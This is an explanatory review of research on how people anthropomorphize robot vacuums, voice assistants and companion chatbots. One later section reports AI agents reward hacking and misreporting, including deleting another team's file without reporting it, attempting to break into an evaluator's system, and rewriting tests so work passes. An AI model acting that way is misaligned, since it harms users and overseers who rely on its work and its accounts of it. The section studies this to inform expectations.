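Many of the forum users could not say why they had named their robots, beyond feeling that it was natural or that the robot "deserved" a name for its work. Others did it for practical reasons, because the family often talked about the robot and needed something to call it, or because they owned several and had to tell them apart. In one house the father called the robot Fred, the children called it R2D2, and the mother used whichever name suited the person she was talking to.

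The 2008 survey fits the practical explanation. Of the 71 people who owned more than one Roomba, 34 (48%) had named their robots, compared with 53 of the 308 who owned just one (17%). But owning several robots is also a sign of enthusiasm, so convenience may not be the only reason. Many of the names were clearly jokes, such as Floorence and Darth Roomba.

Sung and colleagues report that neither naming a Roomba nor talking to it correlated with ascribing a personality to it. In their own counts, however, talking does appear to be correlated. Of the 42 people who talked to their Roombas, 18 (43%) ascribed a personality to the robot, compared with 26 of the other 337 (8%), a gap too large to put down to chance. The researchers do not publish the matching counts for naming, so their claim about naming deserves some caution. Still, 87 people named the robot and only 44 ascribed a personality to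 it, so at least 43 of the 87, about half, named it without ascribing one.

Owners can also be attached to a robot without naming it. One forum user had not named hers because she thought "Roomba" already suited its character, but she called it her baby and said she could not imagine being without it. Another owner described one of his robots as crazy and another as refined, while pointing out that they ran the same or similar software and should not differ much. A researcher who recorded only his descriptions would have wrongly concluded that he believed the robots really had different characters.

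Owners who named their robots were somewhat happier with them. The survey used a scale from 1 ("Horrible. I prefer traditional vacuuming") to 7 ("Heavenly. I cannot live without it"). People who had named their Roombas averaged 4.99, and the rest averaged 4.57. Those who ascribed a personality to their Roombas averaged 5.16, and those who did not averaged 4.60. Both differences are statistically significant but small. The published test result implies that naming accounts for less than 2% of the variation in satisfaction.

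Satisfaction varied much more with how often owners still had to vacuum by hand, so affection for the robot evidently did not stop them from noticing how well it cleaned. Owners who rarely had to vacuum by hand averaged 5.13, those who sometimes did averaged 4.54, and those who always did averaged 3.63.

Sung and colleagues could not tell whether naming the robot made people happier with it or whether people who were already happy with it were more inclined to name it. Owning a second Roomba could also explain the link, because people who buy one presumably liked the first and have a practical reason to use names.

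Satisfaction also differs from a judgment of reliability, since someone can enjoy a robot that often gets stuck. To show that owners who named their robots overrated them, the researchers would have needed to know how well each robot cleaned. The higher ratings could be accurate if those owners also maintained their robots better and so got better results.

### As the novelty fades

Surveys of existing owners don't show how naming begins or how long it lasts. For *Domestic Robot Ecology*, Sung, Grinter and Christensen (2010) gave Roombas to 30 Atlanta-area households that had never owned a robotic appliance, and visited them repeatedly over six months. Participants kept the robots afterwards. The project ran from June 2007 to August 2008, according to the companion methods paper, *Robots in the Wild*.

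Thirteen of the 30 households named the robot within two weeks, a rate between those of the Craigslist sample and the forum users. Six new names were recorded after that. The researchers may have prompted some of these, because by then they had asked every household about naming and shown each one a checklist of activities that included it. The number of households that talked to the robot fell from 19 in the early weeks to 12 by the sixth month.

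The 48 adults in these households rated the robot before and after first running it for about 15 minutes. On average, their rating of how intelligently it operated rose from 3.6 to 4.04 out of 7, and their rating of emotional attachment rose from 3.92 to 4.42. Their rating of its usefulness in cleaning rose from 4.93 to 5.19, but this change was small enough to be due to chance. Seeing the robot move around the house made it seem more intelligent, but there is no clear evidence that people also thought it cleaned better.

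In Switzerland, the social response was weaker from the start. For *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot*, Fink, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) placed Roombas with nine households around Lausanne for six months in 2011, visited each household up to five times and collected cleaning diaries. Only one participant named her robot, calling it Elvis, apparently for fun. With so few households, the difference from Atlanta could be due to chance, although culture and the later date might also have contributed.

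At first, children built walls out of furniture to steer the Swiss robots, and adults showed the robots off to guests. Both activities stopped as the novelty faded, although children up to about age six kept giving their toys rides. People came to describe the robot as just another cleaning tool. Fink and colleagues conclude that researchers had overestimated the social impact of such robots. Their observations fit Heyselaar's suggestion that people stop responding socially to a technology once it becomes familiar. However, most of the households had also stopped using the robot regularly, so they had fewer occasions to talk to it.

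After six months, three of the nine households used the robot routinely, four used it now and then, and two had given it up. None of the three routine users had named it. One of them, a single man who worked in information technology, often came home during the first days to find the robot stuck. Each time, he worked out what had stopped it and removed the cause. Within a week, the robot could clean his apartment while he was out.

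The most attached owner was a 71-year-old woman who lived alone with a dog and two tortoises. She talked to the robot, compared it to her dog, and called the researchers before a holiday because she worried that it would not get enough attention. But she found it of little practical use and stopped running it after about three months, though she still wanted to keep it. She therefore relied on it less than the man who treated his as an engineering problem.

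Participants' opinions of the robot also became less favorable. Fifteen of them rated it five times during the study. Its average usefulness rating peaked at 5.2 out of 7 after the first use and fell to 4.2 by the end. Ratings of its intelligence fell from 4.2 at two weeks to 3.3, although with so few people that decline was not statistically significant.

The people who eventually rejected the robot started with the highest expectations, rating their overall impression at 5.7 on average before they saw it, while those who adopted it started with the lowest, at 4.5. The groups were tiny, but the pattern suggests that the main overestimate came from what people had heard or imagined about robots before they could grow fond of one.

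### What owners believed about reliability

Owners in these studies mostly did not leave their robots unattended more than the robots' performance justified. We would expect them to have done so if naming a robot or feeling affection for it had led them to overestimate its reliability.

The forum users in the 2007 study hoped their Roombas would work well but did not expect them to be flawless. Many watched the robot as it cleaned and freed it when it got trapped under a chair or in the bathroom. Almost all regularly opened it to clean its brushes and motors, which took about 15 minutes, and most did this nearly every time they ran it. They wanted to prevent what they called the "Circle Dance", in which the robot circles on one spot because dust has clogged its sensors. These owners talked the most about personality, and they knew the mechanical cause of the fault and how to prevent it.

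Users often used emotional language about sensible actions. Clearing the floor makes sense even for someone with no feelings about the robot, but forum users said it was the least they could do for such a hard worker. They also said that they "worried" about a robot in danger. In Switzerland, the 71-year-old woman moved a stack of old magazines because she felt sorry for the robot when it kept bumping into them.

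Owners also learned where the robot worked and where it did not. Before the Atlanta households received their Roombas, the researchers asked them to mark on a floor plan where they would run the robot, and every household marked the entire indoor area. Six participants who knew little about technology had drawn their ideas from films and expected abilities such as detecting dirt from a distance. After six months, households tended to run the robot in one room at a time, and one household that had marked all three floors used it only in busy areas such as the living room and kitchen. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had become more specific.

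The Craigslist respondents held a similar view. They relied on the robot for routine cleaning, but about 48% still vacuumed by hand always or occasionally, and another 15% did so rarely. Those who did said the robot missed corners, edges and stairs or could not handle pet hair, and some wanted a deeper clean.

In Switzerland, people who did not trust the robot were unwilling to leave the room or the house while it was running. About a third of all recorded runs lasted no longer than 15 minutes, because people tended to switch the robot off before it could finish and return to its charger. Fink and colleagues note that the robot works best when people leave it alone, so those who kept interrupting it had not learned what it could do unattended and were probably relying on it too little.

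There is also some evidence that owners held mistaken beliefs about their robots. During the first weeks in Atlanta, robots broke a full-size mirror, damaged furniture and swallowed toys. Sung and colleagues say that householders forgave these accidents because they thought the robot was learning about its surroundings. But these Roombas could not map a house, so an owner who expected the robot to learn its way around overestimated how reliable it would become. Thinking of the robot as a pet or a child could easily encourage that error, since pets and children do learn from accidents.

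The belief seems to have done little harm, because the same owners took precautions. They folded rugs, blocked the robot's path with toys and put a book under a lamp to keep the robot from climbing its base. Sung and colleagues are also interpreting what householders told them, and they did not ask the householders to predict whether the accidents would become rarer.

Owners may also mistake a fault for a personality trait. When a Roomba kept hitting one wall or never reached a particular patch of floor, some forum users attributed this to the robot's character. An owner who believes this has less reason to check for a dirty sensor. Nearly all the forum users cleaned their robots anyway, so the belief probably did them little harm, but it could matter more to someone who does no regular maintenance.

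Some owners stayed loyal through repeated breakdowns, though not necessarily because they misjudged the robot's reliability. One participant in the forum study said, "I will always have one until I die." Another had bought her first Roomba about five years earlier and kept buying replacements, even though the early models did not last. She described the technical problems to the researchers herself, so her estimate of the robot's reliability may have been accurate. She may have tolerated more failures than other people would because she enjoyed the robot or hated vacuuming.

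Other owners were less tolerant. One Atlanta household was happy with how well its Roomba cleaned but gave it up after five months because it failed so often. A man in another household stopped using the vacuum after a few attempts because he had to pick things up before every run.

Researchers could test for distortion by asking owners to predict how many of the next ten runs their robot will complete without help, then comparing their predictions with the results. If owners who see a personality in their robots overestimate more than other owners, anthropomorphism would at least be associated with poorer judgment. None of these studies compared owners' expectations with a record of failures. They also concern robots from 2013 or earlier. Newer models that map a home and follow a planned route may get stuck less often, giving owners fewer reasons to watch them and fewer odd movements to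 explain.

### Names and pronouns for voice assistants

Owners of a voice assistant usually don't choose its name. Amazon calls its assistant Alexa, and people normally have to say "Alexa" before the device will respond, so using the name reveals much less about them than naming a vacuum does.

Purington and colleagues (2017) studied customer reviews of the Amazon Echo, the smart speaker people use to talk to Alexa. According to Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar in *"Phantom Friend" or "Just a Box with Information"* (2019), the study counted reviewers as personifying the device if they used the name "Alexa" or a pronoun such as "she". *Alexa, Google, Siri*, a paper on how people perceive these assistants, reports a roughly even split between personal and object pronouns in the reviews, but Purington and colleagues' own abstract reports that object pronouns were in the majority. Either way, a large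 share of reviewers used "it" for a product with a woman's name and voice.

Reviewers were more likely to personify Alexa if they lived with other people or used the device more sociably. In *Personification of the Amazon Alexa*, a study of users' diaries, Lopatovska and Williams (2018) also found personal pronouns and greetings mostly in households of more than one person. These findings suggest that loneliness isn't the main reason people call Alexa "she", since people who live alone would then do it most. People who live together may use the name and pronoun because they often talk about the device with one another, as some Roomba owners did. Lopatovska and Williams classed "please" and "thank you" as mindless responses, the habits that Nass and Moon described, rather than as signs that users saw Alexa as human-like.

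Reviews also have a selection problem because most buyers never write one, and researchers can make it worse through what they look for. Querci and Monsurrò (2021), in *Is it only about Partners and Servants?*, looked for the positive social roles that people give to smart speakers and found three in 85 reviews: partner, servant and affectionate caregiver. This is a reasonable way to discover which roles exist, but it can't show how many owners think in those terms.

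When asked directly, many people seem to place voice assistants somewhere between objects and persons. In *Voice-Based Agents as Personified Things* (2021), Etzrodt and Engesser asked 853 people in one online survey and 435 in another where Alexa and Google's assistant fall between the two. Some classed them as mere things, but most classed them as personified things. People who call an assistant a personified thing have not mistaken it for a person. Their answer also doesn't specify what seems personal about it, which could be only its ability to hold a conversation.

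Pradhan and colleagues found that one person's answer can change from moment to moment. They placed Amazon Echo Dot smart speakers in the homes of seven people aged 65 to 83 for three weeks. None had used a voice assistant before, and all but one lived alone. The researchers interviewed each participant four times, collected short diary entries through daily automated phone calls, and recorded the commands participants gave the device.

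Pradhan and colleagues' participants moved between seeing Alexa as object-like and as human-like, depending on whether they were talking to it, how responsive it was, where it was in the home and how long they'd had it. Those who were lonely or wanted company tended to see it as more human-like, as Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's account of sociality motivation predicts. This does not necessarily conflict with the findings about larger households, since Purington and colleagues counted words in reviews, while Pradhan and colleagues asked a few older people about companionship.

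These shifts make a single questionnaire hard to interpret, because people's responses may depend on whether they have just had a pleasant exchange with the device. They also support Sweeney's argument that people can switch between seeing the device as a fictional character and seeing it as a product. To find out whether users then judge the product on its own merits, researchers would need to know which view people hold when they decide whether to check one of the device's answers.

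More recent work often describes people's ties to smart speakers as parasocial relationships, one-sided bonds like those audiences form with television presenters. Griffin and Powell (2025), in *'Alexa, what do you mean to me?'*, review this research and propose a model of how such relationships form. Other human-like roles are less warm. In a three-week study of 39 users, people typically saw their voice assistant as a servant, a partner or a master, according to YouGov's *A study building on anthropomorphism theory probed user interactions with smart devices*. Successful interactions seemed to depend on the user feeling superior to the assistant. Someone who thinks of Alexa as a servant has anthropomorphized it, but may expect obedience from it rather than good advice.

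The University of Portsmouth describes research in which most participants used their voice assistants for simple tasks such as playing music, checking the weather, switching on lights or setting reminders. Participants enjoyed and trusted the device more when it seemed more human to them. Pitardi, one of the researchers, also attributed their trust to the ease of these tasks. People who have watched an assistant set hundreds of timers correctly have good reason to trust it with the next one, whether or not they call it "she". It would be a problem if they extended that trust to harder questions, which assistants built on large language models invite much more than older ones did.

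The same participants had mixed views about whom the device served. One said, "I am talking with Alexa, and Amazon is listening." Some knew that using the assistant led to more targeted advertising and were happy about that. They understood part of what Amazon had built the product to do, even though they spoke of Alexa as a separate character. But a user who is wary of Amazon and fond of Alexa could still take Alexa's product suggestions as friendly advice.

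## Reading intentions into what a machine does

People need very little evidence to see an intention. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers an animation of moving triangles and a circle. As Freire and colleagues recount, the viewers described a social scene with pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. The shapes had no faces or voices, so the impression must have come mainly from their movements, which the filmmakers had planned.

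A robot vacuum can seem to have intentions even when nobody has planned its route. Early Roombas covered the floor partly by bumping into things and setting off again in a new, semi-random direction. An owner may read this movement as stubbornness or a preference for one side of the room, and some forum users attribute it to the robot's character.

Erratic behaviour seems to encourage people to read intentions into machines. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* describes an experiment by Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues in which people read about gadgets that worked either predictably or unpredictably, and anthropomorphized the unpredictable ones more. Because the researchers controlled the descriptions, the result is evidence that erratic behaviour causes people to humanize a machine. Surveys of vacuum owners could not show that causal link.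 *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* offers a possible explanation. Something that moves unpredictably seems to act by itself, as people do, and observers may then credit it with goals.

Freire and colleagues also discuss an evolutionary explanation by Justin Barrett, who studies the cognitive origins of religion. Barrett argues that people detect agents too readily because this mistake usually did little harm. Someone who mistakes a bush moving in the wind for a predator loses little, but mistaking a predator for a bush may be fatal. This explanation is hard to test, but with machines, too, one mistake can be more harmful than the other. An owner who sees a mood in a faulty vacuum may leave a sensor dirty, while a user who fails to recognize an AI program's goal may lose files.

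*The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* describes people as anthropomorphizing first and questioning that impression later, so a first impression is not yet a settled belief. Researchers can find out what people think on reflection by offering them a mechanical explanation alongside the anthropomorphic one and seeing which they choose.

### Choosing between a mind and a mechanism

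Dennett contrasted the intentional stance with the design stance, in which people predict what a thing will do from how it was built. A driver who expects the car to slow when she presses the brake is taking the design stance. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, point out that people switch between the two. A phone's owner takes a beep to mean that a message has arrived, but when Siri, Apple's voice assistant, gets a question wrong, the same owner may ask it why it is so stupid.

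Marchesi and colleagues built the InStance test around this contrast. Each of its 34 items shows three photographs of the humanoid robot iCub in an everyday scene, with a slider below them between two explanations of the robot's behaviour. One explanation is mechanical, such as a malfunction or calibration, and the other is mental, such as curiosity or a desire. Scores run from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental).

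The 106 Italian speakers who took the test averaged 40.73, which leans towards the mechanical side. Averages for individual scenes ranged from 10 to 78. Of the 89 participants who knew nothing about robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 above. Their ratings bunched towards the two ends of the slider, so people tended to pick one explanation for any given scene.

Marchesi and colleagues conclude that people sometimes take the intentional stance towards the robot iCub, partly because the average rating was significantly above zero. That is a weak test, since an average of zero would require everyone to drag the slider to the mechanical end for every scene. The individual scenes are better evidence. Nine of the 34 averaged above 50, and eight of those showed the robot with a person.

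In the published scores, the 13 scenes with people average about 50 and the other 21 about 35. Marchesi and colleagues report no difference between social and solitary scenes, but they looked at how the answers clustered rather than at these averages. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, found a similar gap when they gave the items to 353 French speakers and kept the 12 that worked best. Scenes where the robot interacted with a human averaged 50.8, and scenes where it was alone averaged 30.6. The robot was the same throughout, although its actions differed between scenes. If the pattern extends to household products, users should read more intention into a voice assistant than into a vacuum, because nearly everything the assistant does is a response to somebody.

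People who enjoy demanding thought leaned slightly more towards mental explanations of the robots' behaviour, with correlations of 0.22 for the social scenes and 0.26 for the solitary ones. Spatola and colleagues had expected them to look past their first impression and choose the mechanical explanation. The correlations are small, but they count against the idea that people see intentions in robots only because they haven't thought about it. People who dislike uncertainty also leaned towards mental explanations, as Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's account of effectance motivation would suggest.

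A robot's behaviour can change how people interpret it even when its appearance stays the same. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* (2024) describes an experiment run with an iCub robot in Genoa and repeated with another in Singapore. Participants gave more intentional explanations after the robot behaved in a human-like way, but not after it behaved like a machine.

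None of these scores measures error. People may choose a mental explanation without believing it literally, and the test offers no third option for people who find both explanations silly. The wording may also have affected the results. Before the study, 14 volunteers with philosophy degrees rated the sentences without the pictures, from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The mechanical sentences averaged 4.3, close to the middle, and the researchers rewrote 15 of the pairs.

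Marchesi and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people used much the same mental terms to explain a humanoid robot's behaviour as a person's, but felt less confident when explaining the robot's. People may therefore be fairly willing to give up such attributions for a better explanation.

### Seeing a purpose in chance

People judging a device's intentions from its behaviour can make three kinds of mistake. They can see a purpose where there is none, credit the device with motives while overlooking the company whose interests it serves, or deny that its behaviour is goal-directed when it is.

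People can easily see purpose in a randomly moving vacuum's path because chance produces more streaks than they expect. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each run has an 80% chance of reaching any given patch of floor, regardless of earlier runs. The chance that the vacuum misses a particular patch three times in a row is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. In a room with 200 such patches, an average of one or two will still be uncleaned after three runs, by chance alone. An owner who notices one of them may decide that the robot avoids it and expect another miss, but the next run still has an 80% chance of reaching it.

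In a real room, a chair leg or a narrow gap may make some patches of floor much harder for the robot to reach. The owner is then right to expect it to keep missing the spot, even though their explanation is wrong.

*The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* adds a finding that bears more directly on reliability. People tend to anthropomorphize unpredictable things, but doing so also makes those things' actions seem more predictable. Someone who decides that a device is "just being moody today" may feel better able to predict what it will do, even if their predictions are no more accurate. Researchers who ask owners to predict their robots' runs could check for this by also asking how confident the owners are.

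### Overlooking the company behind the device

The purposes behind a voice assistant's behaviour are largely those of the company that designed it. Human-like design could lead users to overlook that company by encouraging them to like the assistant as they would a person.

The University of Kansas news release *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (KU News, 2026) describes a partly relevant study. Andrew Chen of the university's business school and his team analysed survey data from 277 voice assistant users. Human-likeness was associated with greater enjoyment, which was in turn associated with lower perceived security risk and less intention to stop using the assistant. Human-likeness had no direct link to perceived risk. Perceived risk fell faster as people became more comfortable. Chen's explanation is that users judge the technology by how it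 makes them feel because they cannot see how it works.

*Sounds Good and Feels Better* used structural equation modelling, which tests how well a proposed chain of causes fits the correlations among people's answers. A good fit does not establish which way the causes run. For example, people who never worried about security may find it easier to enjoy a talking speaker, and people who enjoy it may come to hear it as more human. To support the headline's claim that a human-like voice makes users disregard risks, researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear different voices and measure what they then do, such as whether they change their privacy settings.

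Lower perceived risk is not necessarily an error, since some users may have started out too worried. Security is also only part of the question about intentions. A user can worry a great deal about hackers and never consider what the company itself deliberately does with the data.

Pal, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of trust and its antecedents towards determining users’ behavioral intention*, applied the same kind of model to answers from 675 users of voice devices in two Asian countries. Users trusted the devices more if they found them useful, easy to use and socially present. Their privacy concerns made no difference to their trust. This could mean that people's fondness for a device outweighs their worries. Or they may trust the assistant to do its job while staying wary of its maker, like the Alexa user who remarked that Amazon was listening.

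Users' behaviour suggests that they are still somewhat wary. Pal and colleagues cite earlier findings that people are generally reluctant to shop or handle money through voice devices. This could mean that people like the assistant but have doubts about where their words go, or equally that shopping by voice is awkward.

A rating of privacy concern does not measure what users think happens to their recordings. A user may be anxious and have the facts wrong, or relaxed because they have read the settings page and deleted everything. The Portsmouth interviews come closer to showing what users believe, since some participants knew that using the assistant affected the advertising they saw. But the interviews only describe what a few people understood, and do not show how many were mistaken.

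A better survey would ask factual questions, such as whether the company keeps recordings, whether its staff may listen to them and whether it uses them to choose advertisements. Researchers could check the answers against the company's actual practice and compare users who see the assistant as more human with those who see it as less human. If those who see it as more human knew less, even after allowing for age, education and experience with the device, that would be much stronger evidence that a likeable character makes users less aware of the company behind it.

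### Missing goals that are there

People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a machine only carries out instructions. That assumption is reasonable for a kitchen timer but fits AI agents poorly. These are programs, usually built on large language models, that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing software or booking a trip. An agent pursues a goal in the functional sense that it selects actions that bring a result closer and tries another approach if the first one fails.

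An AI agent sometimes works towards a result the user did not have in mind. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for success on tasks, and an agent can learn to satisfy the measure of success without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often agents built on 20 models cheat in this way. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. One agent, assigned to free up space in storage shared by several teams, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting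 this.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

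The individual figures are imprecise. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to this imprecision. The rates also come from set scenarios, and an agent may have more or fewer opportunities to cheat in ordinary work.

Users cannot easily tell where their own assistant would fall in this table. The brand is a poor guide, since Google's models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%. A friendly manner is no guide, because a company can give any of these models the same name, voice and warm tone. Users who judge an assistant's intentions by how it talks are relying on something its maker can set separately from how it behaves when it has a task to finish.

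The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in tests of hacking skill, where the rules allow models to attack some systems and not others. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model analysed tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than others. In one case, a set-up mistake had made the task impossible, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation system, setting off a security alert. Anyone who thought of the model as a tool that stops when it cannot do the job would not have expected this.

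Ordinary users report milder trouble. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents from public posts, mainly on sites popular with programmers. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions, and a report could carry both labels. About 79% involved either no real damage or a recoverable loss, while 3.4% involved severe harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about an agent that did as it was told, so the collection shows the kinds of problems users report but not how often they occur.

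It is less clear how many users deny that these systems have goals. Chen and colleagues asked American adults about the capacities of language models, and having intentions was in the lowest-rated group. The respondents may have been right if they took "intentions" to mean the conscious kind that people have. Their rating would be a mistake only if it led them to expect that an agent will never work around an obstacle or instruction. To find out, researchers would have to ask people what they think an agent will do when it can't complete a task in the permitted way.

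### Whether intentional language is a mistake

Freire and colleagues warn that experts who use intentional language to describe an AI system may be assuming the very understanding or agency that is in dispute. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", for example, the verb presents the program as a speaker who means something. Fluent, responsive sentences look like the product of a mind, so readers perceive one even if they know that they are dealing with a computer. Freire and colleagues call this linguistic pareidolia and compare it to seeing faces in clouds.

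Defenders of the intentional stance can appeal to Dennett's argument that it is justified if it predicts well. Freire and colleagues also discuss the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, who observe that the impression of talking to an agent soon fades with ELIZA but lasts through long conversations with a modern language model. On this view, people are responding to a real difference between the two programs. Freire and colleagues reply that language models can become less accurate over long conversations, and that even perfect consistency would not show that the attributions are correct, because a better performance might only strengthen the illusion.

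Much of this dispute is about whether the systems really have intentions, but a user can often act sensibly without settling that. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests. A user who thinks "it is trying to get the tests to pass" can foresee that the agent might rewrite the tests instead of repairing the program, and will check what changed, while one who thinks it simply follows instructions has no reason to check. The first description is a better guide to what the agent might do, even if nothing in the agent resembles human desire.

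The design stance can lead to the same precaution. Someone who knows that developers reward agents for passing checks can work out that an agent may pass a check without doing the work. Intentional language is therefore convenient but not necessary, though it may be the only practical way for people who know nothing about training to form the right expectation.

Attributing a goal to an AI becomes misleading when users also assume the rest of human psychology. A person who cheats usually knows that it is wrong, and may confess if asked. AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying intent to deceive. When its researchers asked models what they had done, their answers did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some answers described the action but presented it as allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect a genuine misunderstanding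 of the rules. A user who asks a friendly assistant whether it took shortcuts, and trusts the answer as they would a colleague's, is likely to be misled whether or not the assistant is "lying". News coverage can add to the confusion. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports on a UK evaluation in which agents took unauthorized actions online, and the word "deception" in the headline encourages readers to assume a motive.

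People also tend to infer character from intentions, so they may judge an assistant that has behaved well to be honest. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gives a reason to resist this inference. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models, how often an agent cheated depended heavily on what it had seen. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and they had no teammates' work to copy, 33% cheated in the first round, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed. The effect carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a successful cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

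In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. So someone who has watched an agent handle ten tasks honestly on its own has little basis for predicting what it will do once it shares its work with other agents.

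## Emotional attachment and the effect of a warm manner

Users also judge a system by how it treats them. Someone who tells a chatbot about a bad day and gets a sympathetic reply may come to feel that it cares. This is a judgment about the system's intentions, and it can be wrong. Users may also think the system is more reliable if they take its kind manner as a sign that its answers are sound.

### How a chatbot comes to seem caring

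People usually hear sympathetic words from someone who has noticed how they feel. Freire and colleagues argue that fluent dialogue, apparent memory and responsive wording can make a program's computations look like care.

Chatbots often use warm wording. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, used automated classifiers to label four weeks of conversations with ChatGPT. In text chats, about 47% of the chatbot's messages counted as empathetic and 27% as reminders to look after one's emotional health. The chatbot also "disclosed" personal facts, thoughts and feelings about as much as the participants did. Confiding in each other is a sign of closeness between friends, so a user could easily read these replies the same way.

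*The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use* argues that people may become attached to a chatbot before they trust it, because they respond to the conversation before they have thought about how reliable the system is. Psychologists have often assumed that people must trust someone before they become attached. If the paper is right, some users would already be fond of a chatbot by the time they first had reason to doubt it.

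Owners have also formed bonds with robots that could not hold a conversation. In 2003, Friedman, Kahn and Hagman published a study of online forums for owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog. About 60% of the people who posted wrote about the robot's mental states, and a similar share wrote about a social rapport with it. Like the Roomba forum, these forums attracted enthusiasts, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary owners. But even the enthusiasts seem not to have treated AIBO as a real dog, since few wrote as though it had moral standing, such as a right to respect.

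Users of Replika, a companion chatbot, show a similar mixture. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes a study that combined Reddit posts about Replika with interviews of 21 users. Users found that AI friends eased loneliness and were always available, but could become addictive. They also observed that AI friends lack sentience and often just agree with the user. So at least some users took comfort in the program while knowing its flaws as a source of advice. Interviews cannot show whether they kept those flaws in mind when they later asked it what to do.

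Fondness for a chatbot also falls short of attachment in the psychological sense. Attachment researchers look for a figure who comforts a person in distress and gives them the confidence to explore, and whose absence upsets them. According to *Human-AI attachment*, some researchers want to apply the same standard to chatbots. A user would count as attached only if they turned to the chatbot when upset, consistently felt safer or comforted because of it, and suffered when separated from it, so affectionate posts and daily use would not be enough.

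### When a company changes the companion

Users sometimes face such a separation when a company alters or withdraws a companion. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of research on these events, associates them with distress, but the evidence does not show that they cause it. Users' earlier vulnerabilities may also contribute. Badly upset users are probably also more likely to post about it, so public reactions can make distress look more common than it is.

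Grief over a chatbot does not show that the user misunderstood it. The user has lost something they valued, and as *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* points out, a technically comparable assistant may not feel like the same companion. The editorial proposes the term "AI attachment dysregulation" for lasting distress or disruption when someone cannot adapt to losing a particular AI relationship, but presents it as a hypothesis to test, not an established syndrome.

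Any mistake would be in what the user expected beforehand. Someone who thinks of a companion as loyal may forget that a company can change the companion's personality in an update. This would be another case of overlooking the company behind the product, but researchers would have to ask users about their expectations before the update to show it.

### Trials lasting several weeks

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished. Random assignment helps separate the effect of a chatbot from people's reasons for seeking one out, which forum posts and interviews cannot do.

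Chatting with Replika made no significant difference to participants' loneliness, relationships or social health, which the researchers measured with questions about things like belonging to a community. It didn't satisfy their desire to connect either. The Replika group reported a stronger desire to connect than the word-game group after one week and after two, at about 1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale, but the difference had disappeared by the last day.

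Participants also rated Replika on 22 items about experience, agency, consciousness and human likeness. Loneliness at the start did not predict these ratings (correlation 0.03), but wanting company, support or someone to talk to did (0.40). This supports Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's idea that people anthropomorphize when they want contact with others. It also suggests that researchers should not use loneliness as a stand-in for that desire, since some lonely people have given up on company.

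People who saw Replika as more human also reported that it had affected their social lives more (0.52), mostly for the better. Yet their anthropomorphism scores were not significantly related to their social health scores. They may therefore have overestimated how much the chatbot was helping them. The evidence for this is weak, because the social health scores were also self-reports and may not have been sensitive enough to detect a small improvement in three weeks.

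Guingrich and Graziano then tested whether anthropomorphism was a mediator, a step through which wanting company influenced the social effects people reported. They estimated that it accounted for about 57% of the link between the two. But the direction of cause is uncertain, because they had not randomly assigned anyone to anthropomorphize Replika, and participants rated its human qualities and its social effects in the same surveys. Someone who felt that the chatbot had done them good might have credited it with more of a mind as a result.

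The word games give another reason for caution. Participants also anthropomorphized the games, perhaps by treating them as opponents, and those who did so more reported larger social effects. In the mediation analysis, the estimated link between anthropomorphism and social effects was 0.31 for the games and 0.30 for Replika. Seeing a mind in a word game is unlikely to have changed anyone's family relationships, so some of this link may come from people who give high ratings to everything. The groups differed more clearly in who anthropomorphized, since wanting company predicted it for Replika but not for the games.

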